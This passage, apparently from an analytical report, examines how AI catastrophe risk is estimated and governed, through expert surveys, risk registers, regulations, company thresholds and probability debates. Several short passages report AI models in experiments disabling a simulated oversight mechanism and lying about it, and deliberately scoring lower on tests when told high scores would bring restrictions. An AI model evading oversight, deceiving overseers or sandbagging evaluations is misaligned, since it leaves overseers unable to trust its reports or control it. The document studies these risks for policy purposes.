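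Bengio and colleagues separate these risks by the kind of evidence behind them. Criminals and state-linked attackers already use AI, so the evidence on cyberattacks includes real cases. The evidence on biological weapons is less direct. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons, but nobody knows how far practical obstacles would still stop a novice. The evidence on loss of control comes from theory and laboratory experiments. In one experiment, some models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. Bengio and colleagues concluded that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities needed for a real loss of control. They wrote this before companies disclosed break-ins by AI agents later in 2026.

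A later edition of the *International AI Safety Report* gives no probability for loss of control. It reports that some experts consider loss of control implausible while others think it could end in human extinction. It attributes the disagreement to different views about what future systems will be able to do, whether they will tend to act against people's intentions, and how much access people will give them. The first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), described a similar split, with some experts expecting severe dangers within a few years and others thinking they were decades away.

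Policymakers can learn from this what the dispute is about, but "some" and "others" could mean an even split or a handful of dissenters. Surveys can measure how many experts hold each view, although the AI Impacts results showed that the answers depend on how the question is worded.

The report does give percentages for technical progress. Forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon advance as far in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among AI experts and 8% among superforecasters. Experts also gave a 50% chance that AI would solve 55% of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by 2027, and the same chance that it would solve 75% by 2030. By the middle of 2026, the best published score on the test's first three tiers was 88%. The two sets of problems may not match exactly, but the forecasts were evidently too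 cautious, which readers can see only because the experts gave numbers.

Bengio and colleagues use four OECD scenarios for the wider course of AI up to 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and call all four plausible. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives British officials five such scenarios. According to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), these range from slower progress with less disruption than expected to a take-off with strong growth, widespread job losses and "severe risks".

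Scenarios help test whether a policy would work in several different futures. They don't show how much to spend on preparing for each one, because a "plausible" future could have a 2% chance of happening or a 60% chance. In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, for example, the median estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. Someone who knows only that slow and rapid progress are both plausible can say only that the overall risk is somewhere between 2% and 10%.

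### The United Nations panel

In 2025, the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI with 40 members from all regions. The panel's first publication, the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026), covers a wider range of topics than Bengio and colleagues do, including human rights, children, languages and the environment. The United Nations (2026) says a comprehensive report will follow in 2027.

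The preliminary report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. The panel's forty members can agree more easily on a vague sentence than on a number. For instance, the panel warns that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", which is compatible with any probability above zero.

The panel says that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make biological weapons, but that scientists still poorly understand the extent of the risk and the conditions under which it could lead to a deliberate pandemic. It also finds little evidence on whether existing rules for AI work.

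The UN panel's mandate excludes military uses of AI, and therefore autonomous weapons and any state programme for biological weapons. In the Delphi study, weapons and cyberattacks had the second-highest average probability of catastrophe. A government that relied only on the panel would have no assessment of a large part of that category.

The panel reports conflicting estimates of AI's economic effects. Cautious studies put AI's contribution to productivity at under 1% over ten years, others project an economy 5–7% larger, and in one scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold while wages fall sharply. The panel presents these figures together and explains that they depend on different assumptions. It could have presented the published estimates of catastrophe in the same way without endorsing any of them.

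The two international assessments agree on many points, but they are not independent. Yoshua Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the UN panel that produced the other. Two of the panel's members were senior advisers to the report he chairs, and the panel cites that report repeatedly.

### National risk registers

Governments that prepare for floods, pandemics and terrorism need a way to compare them. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of an internal assessment of the most serious risks to the country. For each risk, officials describe a "reasonable worst case" and place it on a grid of likelihood against impact. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessments* gives the levels of the grid in an earlier edition:

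| Level | On the likelihood scale | On the impact scale |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Over 25% | Catastrophic |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited |
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Minor |

The percentage is the chance that the scenario happens at least once in the assessment period. In the 2023 edition that period was five years for accidents and natural hazards but two years for malicious attacks, so a 4% chance meant about 0.8% a year for a flood and 2% a year for a terrorist attack.

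The register deals with sudden events, but officials have treated AI mainly as a "chronic" risk. Jarvis (2026) said in a parliamentary answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, that the 2025 register refers to AI this way. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), which covers 26 medium- to long-term challenges, gives the details. Jarvis added that the science ministry keeps a separate AI risk register, which includes loss-of-control scenarios.

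AI also affects the sudden events on the grid. Defence Online (2026) reported that the 2026 edition added seven risks, including election interference and several kinds of cyberattack, at a time when AI was making such attacks more sophisticated and more common. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes one of the new scenarios, in which an attacker disables a water company's control systems and recovery takes months. The score for that scenario covers attacks with and without AI, so it does not show how much of the danger comes from AI.

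The United States has produced a broader assessment, covering asteroids, supervolcanoes, pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and AI. A 2022 law required the government to examine threats to human civilisation, and the research organisation RAND published the result in 2024 as *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*. RAND could use geological and astronomical records for the natural hazards but had nothing similar for AI, which it treated largely as a technology that could make the other dangers worse. The law asks for a new report only every ten years, although AI changes every few months.

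### What a grid hides

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that a typical grid of this kind can correctly and unambiguously rank fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of risks. Many pairs fall in the same square, and others end up in the wrong order.

In one of his examples, the more likely a risk is, the less harm it does. Suppose that a grid calls a probability high if it is above 50% and a loss high if it is above $50 million. A risk that is high on both scales gets the rating "high", on one scale "medium" and on neither "low". Now take a set of risks for which the probability in percent and the loss in millions always add up to 75:

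| Risk | Probability | Loss | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65% | $10 million | Medium | $6.5 million |
| B | 37.5% | $37.5 million | Low | $14.1 million |
| C | 10% | $65 million | Medium | $6.5 million |

Every risk rated "low" in this set has a larger expected loss than every risk rated "medium", so anyone who used the ratings to set priorities would do worse than by choosing at random. This pattern is common in practice because the worst disasters tend to be rare.

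The British grid has a further problem with extreme risks, because its top level of impact has no upper limit. In the 2023 edition, more than 1,000 deaths were enough to reach it. A 0.1% chance of 1,500 deaths and a 0.1% chance that everyone in the country dies would fall in the same square, although the expected number of deaths is 1.5 in one case and about 69,000 in the other. The lowest level of likelihood is just as broad, covering both one chance in 600 and one in a billion. Most estimates of human extinction from AI over the next few years belong in the square for lowest likelihood and highest impact, where the grid distinguishes least between risks. The grid works better for its main purpose, helping local authorities and businesses prepare for emergencies they could manage.

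### Scales of likelihood and confidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, has a different way of reporting uncertainty. Its authors use fixed terms for probability:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
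| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The IPCC rates confidence separately from likelihood, in five levels from very low to very high, based on how good the evidence is and how far the experts agree. Its 2007 report also gave confidence a numerical meaning, so that "high confidence" meant about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct. Readers could easily confuse this with likelihood, and since 2010 the IPCC's guidance has treated confidence as a qualitative judgement.

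One scale measures how likely an event is, and the other measures how much confidence the estimate deserves. The fair coin and the untested bent coin were both estimated to have a 50% chance of landing heads, but only the estimate for the fair coin deserves high confidence.

British government reports on AI use a similar scale for likelihood. In 2025 the National Cyber Security Centre warned that until 2027 AI would "almost certainly" continue to help attackers break into computer systems. An earlier paper, the UK Government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, used the same phrase about improvements in open-source models. On the scale British intelligence analysts use, "almost certain" means at least 95%. "Likely" means 55–75% on that scale but 66–100% on the IPCC's, so readers need to know which scale a report uses.

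The British forecasts also predict that existing trends will continue, which is much easier to judge than whether a trend will end in catastrophe. Another UK government paper, *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, stopped at 2025 because progress was so fast and researchers disagreed about how to measure it.

Neither Bengio and colleagues nor the UN panel grades findings on scales like these, though a confidence scale would suit their material. The finding that criminals use AI in cyberattacks would get high confidence because there is plenty of evidence and little dispute. Any statement about the likelihood of losing control of AI would get low confidence because there is little evidence and experts disagree.

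The IPCC's likelihood scale is less suitable, because a number or a range is clearer than a word for rare disasters. The AI Impacts survey's median of 5% for extinction or something comparably bad would be "very unlikely" on this scale, which sounds reassuring even though hardly anyone would board a plane with a 5% chance of crashing. "Exceptionally unlikely" covers both a probability just under 1% and one in a billion.

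| Assessment | Subject | Main evidence | How it reports likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI | Published research, including experiments and forecasts | In words; percentages for AI progress only |
| UN panel, 2026 | Civilian benefits and risks of AI | Published research | In words; figures for economic effects |
| UK risk register, 2026 | Sudden national emergencies | Officials' and experts' judgement of a reasonable worst case | Bands on a grid |
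| UK cyber centre, 2025 | AI and cyberattacks until 2027 | Intelligence and expert judgement | Words with fixed numerical meanings |
| RAND, 2024 | Six global catastrophes | Physical records and published research | Depends on the hazard |

### What Europe and California require

Companies know more about their own systems than any government panel does, and they are now expected to assess catastrophic risks under two sets of rules. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Twenty-seven companies had signed it by December 2025, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other set of rules is a California law, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act.

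| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations |
| Harms | Large-scale harm, especially from weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident of certain kinds |
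| Assessment | Identify the risks, test the model, model how harm could happen, and estimate its probability and severity | Publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise the results when releasing a new model |
| Acceptable risk | The company sets the criteria | The company sets the criteria |

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophe far more broadly than most surveys do. The Delphi study's threshold of 1 million deaths, for example, is 20,000 times California's. A company that reports a "catastrophic risk" under SB 53 may therefore mean an event closer in scale to an air crash than to the collapse of a society.

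The Code requires more analysis than the Californian law but gives little guidance on how to do it. As Jackson and colleagues point out, it calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining the term, and specialists do not agree on what it means. One company might build a quantitative model like SaferAI's, another might write a few paragraphs about possible attacks, and both could claim to have met the requirement. The Code also lets companies express their estimates as numbers, scores or words, so the results may be impossible to compare.

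The reason for this flexibility is that companies might otherwise have had to keep using a method that regulators fixed in 2025, even after researchers had found a better one. But the vagueness leaves a regulator with little basis for rejecting a poor assessment. Governments are unsure how good the methods are. When a member of the British parliament asked whether risk modelling for the most advanced AI was adequate, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, responded by describing the work of the government's AI Security Institute.

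### What companies promise

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI developers promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated one. Bengio and colleagues compare the frameworks as they stood in December 2025. Most cover biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that acts or carries out AI research on its own. The frameworks mostly omit gradual harms, such as the concentration of power.

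| Company | What triggers the strongest measures | Response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Abilities that could open unprecedented routes to severe harm | Halt development until safeguards meet the required standard |
| Meta | A "critical" level of risk | Stop development |
| Amazon | Abilities that could cause significant public harm if misused | No public release without suitable safeguards |
| xAI | Scores on public tests of dangerous abilities | Stronger safeguards |
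| NVIDIA | The top score on a five-level scale of model risk | Detailed assessment, which an independent committee must approve |

Nearly all of these are capability thresholds, even where a company uses the word "risk". A capability threshold concerns what a model can do, while a risk threshold concerns how likely harm is and how bad it would be. Suppose that a model gives a novice a 10% chance of making a dangerous pathogen, that there is a 1% chance each year of a novice trying, and that a finished pathogen has a 20% chance of getting past other defences. The yearly chance of an attack is

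0.01 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.0002

or 1 in 5,000. If the company then blocks nine out of ten requests for help, and a blocked novice has no chance of success, the risk falls to 1 in 50,000, although the model is as capable as before. With a limit of 1 in 10,000, the model would fail without the safeguard and pass with it. A capability threshold gives the same reading in both cases and can only tell the company that it needs a safeguard, not how good the safeguard has to be.

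Capability thresholds are practical because a company can act on them without knowing how many people would attempt an attack. In 2025, several developers applied stronger safeguards as a precaution because they could not rule out that their new models had crossed a threshold. But using thresholds depends on tests that reveal what a model can do. Models can increasingly distinguish tests from ordinary use, and in some experiments they scored lower when told that a high score would lead to restrictions.

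Some companies judge a new model by its marginal risk, the amount it adds to the danger from models and technologies that already exist. This is sensible for a single decision, since withholding a model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is freely available. But over many decisions, the total risk can grow without limit. If ten successive models each add 10% to the existing risk, and everyone accepts each increase, the risk ends up 2.6 times as high (1.1¹⁰).

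A few company reports assess the risk itself as well as the model's capabilities. In October 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on whether its model Claude Opus 4 might sabotage the company's work in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic judged the risk to be "very low, but not completely negligible". METR reviewed the report and agreed with the conclusion but not with all of the reasoning. The report explains its argument in enough detail for outsiders to look for weak points. But it gives no number or defined scale, so they cannot tell whether "very low" means 1% or one in a million, or whether a later model also rated "very low" poses a higher risk.

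Outsiders also have few ways to check whether companies keep their promises. Bengio and colleagues found no standardised external audits, and they cite a study in which companies kept some earlier voluntary commitments much better than others. The United Nations panel adds that developers define the thresholds themselves, without outside verification.

### One failure in a billion flight hours

Aviation regulators set a numerical limit on the probability of catastrophic failures, which are normally those that would cause the loss of the plane. In a large passenger aircraft, each such failure must have an average probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour.

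Regulators derived this figure from experience. Serious accidents used to happen about once in a million flight hours, and about a tenth of them were due to failures in the aircraft's systems. Regulators decided that new designs should do no worse, which allowed one such accident in 10 million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could destroy it, and divided the allowance equally:

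10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹

Engineers calculate an aircraft's probability of failure from the failure rates of its parts, because they can test the parts but nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years. Accident records later show whether the calculated probability is about right.

Aviation's limit of one catastrophe per billion hours would be too lax for AI. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week. If each of them used it for one hour a week, that would add up to more than 52 billion hours a year, and the limit would allow more than 52 catastrophes a year. A plane crash kills hundreds of people at most, while the AI catastrophes in the surveys start at a million deaths. A limit for AI would have to apply to the whole world over a fixed period and become stricter as the harm increases.

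A limit on risk would also have to be shared among companies, because a separate limit for each one would not account for their combined risk. If ten companies were each allowed to create a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, the public would face a yearly risk of about 1 in 1,000, assuming the risks were independent.

### Arguments over numerical limits

The main argument for a numerical limit is that companies already accept some level of risk each time they release a model, but rarely disclose it. If they had to state the level, the public could object to it, and regulators could compare it with the risk society tolerates from nuclear plants or aircraft. A numerical limit also applies equally to every company and every route to harm, while a capability threshold covers only the abilities that someone anticipated and listed.

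Touzet and colleagues describe how such a system could work. Developers would model the risks, independent experts would audit the models, and regulators would compare the results with preset limits before allowing a release. Setting the limits would be a political decision, because it depends on how much danger people will accept for the benefits of AI.

The main argument against a limit is that the estimates are too uncertain to compare with it. In SaferAI's study of cyberattacks, human experts sometimes estimated an increase in risk more than ten times as large as the AI estimators did. If one team puts a risk at 1 in 3,000 and another at 1 in 30,000, a limit of 1 in 10,000 would forbid the release under the first estimate and permit it under the second. The company would then have a strong reason to hire the second team. Independent auditors could catch obvious bias, but they would have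 no accident record to settle an honest disagreement.

A precise limit may also distract from risks that the models leave out. A company could spend years reducing a calculated risk from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 50,000 while the larger danger came from a scenario that nobody had modelled.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung propose a compromise in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). Companies would first decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to set their capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding about a particular model. In the pathogen example, a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year allows a novice's chance of success, *q*, to be at most

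q = 0.0001 / (0.01 × 0.20) = 5%

so the company would need stronger safeguards for any model that raised the chance above 5%. The uncertain numbers still matter, since the threshold would be 0.5% if attempts were ten times as common. But the company would have to make its assumptions in advance, before it had a finished model that it wanted to sell, and outsiders could challenge each one. This seems a better use of rough estimates than treating a single calculated risk as permission to release.

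Besides using probabilities, aviation regulators require that no single failure, however unlikely, can destroy the aircraft. Touzet and colleagues found the same combination of calculated risks and firm guarantees in all five industries they studied, including nuclear power and finance. AI developers cannot yet offer comparable guarantees, because they do not design a model's internal workings part by part. Regulators would therefore have to rely more on a numerical limit for AI than they do for aviation, even though the estimates supporting it would be much weaker.

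## Whether a probability can express the uncertainty

On 8 September 2026, the AI researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was right. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, that is, for ensuring that an AI far more capable than people would do what people intend. Within two days Coxon's post had over 150 million views, according to Fortune (2026), and news organisations in several countries were reporting Hubinger's number.

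### What the figure left open

Hubinger gave only a lower limit, so his statement is as consistent with an estimate of 11% as with one of 80%. He gave no method, and GDN Online noted that he did not explain how AI might wipe people out. He also called the risk from existing models low and said he was worried about systems that might soon improve themselves. His number therefore combines at least two judgements, how likely such systems are within ten years and how likely they are to kill everyone. Two people could both arrive at 10% while disagreeing about the pace of AI and its danger. One might put the chance of such systems at 80% and the chance that they would then kill everyone at 12.5%, while the other might put these chances at 20% and 50%.

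Some coverage lost these details. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) and the computer scientist Cal Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* repeated the figure without the reassurance about existing models. Maxwell's *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (2026) kept the reassurance, but its headline changed "more than 10%" to 10%. Briefly's *Shut It Down* called Hubinger a former employee. Shendruk's *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026) quoted him correctly but then moved his deadline to 2030. A 10% risk over a decade would mean only about 4% by the end of 2030 if the danger were the same every year, and less if it comes mostly from later systems, as Hubinger's remarks suggest.

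Critics objected to the number itself. Shendruk called it "a hunch with a percent sign". In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) argued that people who hear 10% from the head of a safety team assume it is an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting such events. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that some of the warning could be marketing before Anthropic's stock market debut. Newport thought the warning really applied only to AI agents with hacking tools and few safeguards that run for days without supervision, and that companies could simply stop building them.

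*Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton backed the warning. Hinton was more guarded about the number, telling the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable" but that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate, according to *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026). *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) recounts that he had told CNN a month earlier that anyone who gives such a probability is making a wild guess.

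Harford also cites a much lower forecast from the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project that uses AI systems as forecasters. The project puts the chance of AI killing about a tenth of humanity by 2050 at less than 5%. This forecast is inconsistent with Hubinger's, because if AI killed everyone, it would also have killed a tenth.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers agreed to advise a new institute for mathematicians who work on AI safety because he did not know how worried he ought to be. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) reasons that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million (0.001 × 8.2 billion). The result is the same whether the total risk is 1% or 30%, but it depends on the 0.1% reduction, which is at least as hard to estimate as the total risk. The 0.1% also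 has to mean a tenth of a percentage point. If mathematicians instead removed a thousandth of a 10% risk, the expected saving would be about 820,000 lives.

Gowers admits that he had avoided the subject, partly because a high estimate would give him duties he did not want. He asks whether he could face his young grandson if he came to believe in a 30% chance of extinction within five years and did not make a big effort to reduce it. He then turns from numbers to arguments, such as those about whether an AI would need to want anything to be dangerous. He says he is far too uncertain to recommend a particular position.

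### The case against using these probabilities in policy

Two years before Hubinger's post, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should disregard such figures. Their concern is with the use of state power. They accept that a unique event can have a probability, and they don't object to forecasting as research. If two people announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, everyone would ask for their evidence. Similarly, a government that restricts what people may do, for example by banning the open release of AI models, owes them reasons they could accept. Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways for a forecaster to supply those reasons.

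One way to estimate a probability is by induction from past cases. A car insurer can choose between several groups of comparable drivers, and its estimate might change by 20% depending on the choice, which is accurate enough for its purposes. Past cases that might be compared with human extinction from AI include animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but none of them shows whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. The same kind of case can also support very different estimates. A reader of the forum post *AI might kill everyone* points out that a typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which suggests a 1 in 100,000 risk of extinction per decade. The worried experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project also started from extinct mammals, but they chose those that died out after humans arrived, and their median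 estimate was at least 20%.

A forecaster could also deduce a probability from a theory, as is possible for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, and physicists can calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. There is no comparable theory for AI. Some researchers estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but their assumptions are much less well supported than those about asteroids, and the result doesn't measure the risk of losing control of AI.

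The remaining basis for a probability is subjective judgement. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that the two estimates differ by a factor of at least 100. When they read the forecasters' reasons, they found speculation that anyone might offer and no quantitative models. The public's answers are even less stable. Asking for "1 in X" instead of a percentage changed the median by a factor of 600,000.

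They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people often enter AI research believing the technology is powerful, and because a high estimate has become a sign of commitment within the safety community. They acknowledge that other biases could push estimates down, but think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict AI.

They argue that a good record on other questions would not settle which forecasters to trust, because ordinary scoring hardly penalises people who exaggerate rare risks. They imagine two forecasters predicting events whose probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. Under the logarithmic rule, which scores forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the other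 forecaster is better.

This calculation exaggerates the problem because it assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck in the questions outweighs the difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough. If all the questions were about events with a probability below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. Narayanan and Kapoor are still right, however, that skill at forecasting rare floods or bankruptcies would not prove skill at forecasting the end of humanity.

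### Deciding without a probability

A government that ignores the estimates still has to decide what to do. Suppose a safety measure costs $100 billion and would halve the risk of a disaster that would do $80 trillion of damage. If *p* is the risk without the measure, the expected benefit exceeds the cost when

p × 0.5 × $80 trillion > $100 billion

or when *p* is above 0.25%. A government that rejects the measure as too expensive acts as if the risk were lower than that, even if nobody in the room has mentioned a number.

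A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argued that the uncertainty also applies to the essay's own claim that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction. If nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to see how anyone could be confident of this claim. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that are helpful even if the risk is negligible. The reader asked why policies should not also have to be helpful if the risk is high.

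These replies show that a government cannot stay neutral by refusing to estimate. They do not show that 10% is a good estimate, or that any precise estimate is available. In the example, officials need only judge whether the risk is above 0.25%, so someone torn between 1% and 30% can support the measure without choosing between them. But uncertainty alone does not justify putting the risk above the threshold, as the 5% guess about the Yellowstone supervolcano showed.

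A government might also reject the measure for reasons unrelated to its estimate of the risk, such as fairness or liberty. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, hold that the state must justify restrictions. But the people whom an AI disaster would kill have not agreed to the risk, and aviation regulators require the manufacturer to show that a new aircraft is safe before it carries passengers. Better forecasts would not settle who should bear the burden of proof for AI.

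Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about expected values. If extinction counts as an almost infinite loss because it prevents all future lives, even a tiny probability of it can seem to justify any sacrifice. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. The problem comes mainly from the size of the loss. A policymaker who accepted that valuation but refused to discuss probabilities would find it harder to dismiss far-fetched dangers.

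A single probability is not enough to choose a policy. Another reader gives the example of an asteroid on course for the Earth. If governments would certainly deflect it, the risk of extinction is close to zero, but they still need to deflect it. The value of a policy depends on how much it changes the risk, so a treaty that lowers the risk from 10% to 4% is worth more than one that lowers it from 30% to 29%. The reader doubts that anyone can define what the risk would be without AI safety measures, because companies have to make their systems controllable in order to sell them. The Delphi study's comparison of "business as usual" with pragmatic efforts was one attempt to address this problem.

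Harford adds that even an accurate number may leave out what a planner needs to know. He recalls a mainframe computer maker whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. Even a perfect forecast might not have helped the company, because the planners had not asked whether people would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a government that knew the correct probability of extinction would still not know whether to guard laboratories, computer networks or the AI companies themselves.

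### Numbers and vague words

Researchers speaking to the public can use a phrase such as "a small but serious chance" instead of a number. *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"* (Valentine, 2026) considers this and other options. Valentine agrees with the critics that a number from an expert implies a method, because most of the probabilities people meet in daily life, such as rain forecasts and the odds of surviving surgery, come from a method. A client whose financial adviser put the chance of ruin at 0.05% would be angry to learn that the figure was a guess.

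But vague words lose information. "Serious" could describe both Hubinger's estimate and a superforecaster's 0.4%, so two officials could agree that the risk is serious without discovering that one thinks it is 25 times as high as the other does. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the risk at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this as evidence that people interpret numbers too differently for the numbers to be useful. It is better evidence that numbers are useful, because if Khan had said only that she thought the risk was low, nobody would have noticed how far her idea of "low" was from theirs.

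Numbers can also suggest far more precision than they have. The forum post *My P(doom) is 17.42%* gives its estimate to two decimal places, but also reports that an earlier method, since abandoned, had lowered the estimate by more than a factor of ten. The second decimal place is meaningless when a change of method can change the estimate that much.

Valentine's most informative suggestion is to give the number with a warning that there are no good models and that researchers disagree about basic assumptions. Valentine concedes that others tend to drop the warning when they quote the number, and some reports likewise left out Hubinger's remarks about existing models. Speakers could also cite survey results, but these don't tell the public what the speaker thinks.

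Researchers and the public may understand the same number differently, even when it is quoted accurately. According to Axios, 10% can be shorthand inside an AI company for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Most other people hear it as they would a 10% chance of their plane crashing. They cannot tell from a single probability which of these the speaker means.

### Belief, plausibility and ignorance

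Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes reporting ignorance separately. Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, draws on evidence theory, a branch of mathematics that dates from the 1970s. He asks the reader to imagine a six-sided die with only three sides visible. One has a star and two are blank. The question of whether the next roll will be a star has three reasonable answers:

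| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How strong is the evidence for a star? (belief) | 1/6 | One side is known to have a star |
| How far is a star still possible? (plausibility) | 4/6 | Only two sides are known to be blank |
| How probable is a star? | 1/3 | One of the three visible sides has a star |

In ordinary probability, a 1/6 chance of a star would mean a 5/6 chance of no star. Belief differs because the three unseen sides are not evidence for either result. Lohn gives the example of a witness who is 80% reliable and accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. Her testimony supports his guilt with a strength of 80%. The other 20% means only that she may not know, so it is not evidence of his innocence.

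Lohn writes an expert's view as a triplet [C, N, I], where C is certainty that a catastrophe will happen, N is certainty that it will not, and I is ignorance. The three add up to one, and

belief = C

plausibility = C + I = 1 − N

probability = C / (C + N)

For the die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. For AI, very different triplets can yield the same probability:

| Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
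|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 0.25/1 = 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 0.001/0.004 = 25% |
| [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] | 0.05% | 99.85% | 0.0005/0.002 = 25% |
| [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] | 0.05% | 50.05% | 0.0005/0.5 = 0.1% |

The expert in the first row claims to know everything relevant and thinks a catastrophe will happen in one case out of four, while the expert in the second row has almost no evidence either way. A policymaker who hears "25%" from both would not know that research could greatly change the second expert's mind but not the first's. Hubinger's figure has the same ambiguity. A probability of 10% could come from [0.1, 0.9, 0] or from [0.001, 0.009, 0.99], and only the second fits the idea that the figure is shorthand for great uncertainty.

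The last two rows show how the worried experts and the sceptics in the 2023 project could have found the case for catastrophe equally strong and still reported 25% and 0.1%. They would have disagreed about the case against it and about how much they did not know. Lohn thinks the two groups' stated reasons make this unlikely, but nobody can be sure because the organisers did not ask them about it.

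The weak part of this scheme is the formula for probability, which ignores I. It gives a probability of 100% for an expert with slight evidence for a catastrophe and none against it, such as [0.25, 0, 0.75]. If the ignorance is instead shared equally between the two outcomes, the probability is 62.5% for the same expert, and 49.9% instead of 25% for the expert in the second row of the table. Getting a probability from a triplet therefore still requires deciding how to treat the ignorance, which was the original difficulty.

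### Combining two experts

Lohn also shows how to combine experts. Suppose expert A says 15% and expert B says 20%, and each claims to have no ignorance. An analyst who considers them only 30% reliable multiplies their figures by 0.3 and counts the other 70% as ignorance. A's triplet becomes [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and B's becomes [0.06, 0.24, 0.7]. The analyst then multiplies every part of one triplet by every part of the other:

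| | B: catastrophe (0.06) | B: no catastrophe (0.24) | B: ignorance (0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: catastrophe (0.045)** | 0.0027, catastrophe | 0.0108, conflict | 0.0315, catastrophe |
| **A: no catastrophe (0.255)** | 0.0153, conflict | 0.0612, no catastrophe | 0.1785, no catastrophe |
| **A: ignorance (0.7)** | 0.0420, catastrophe | 0.1680, no catastrophe | 0.4900, ignorance |

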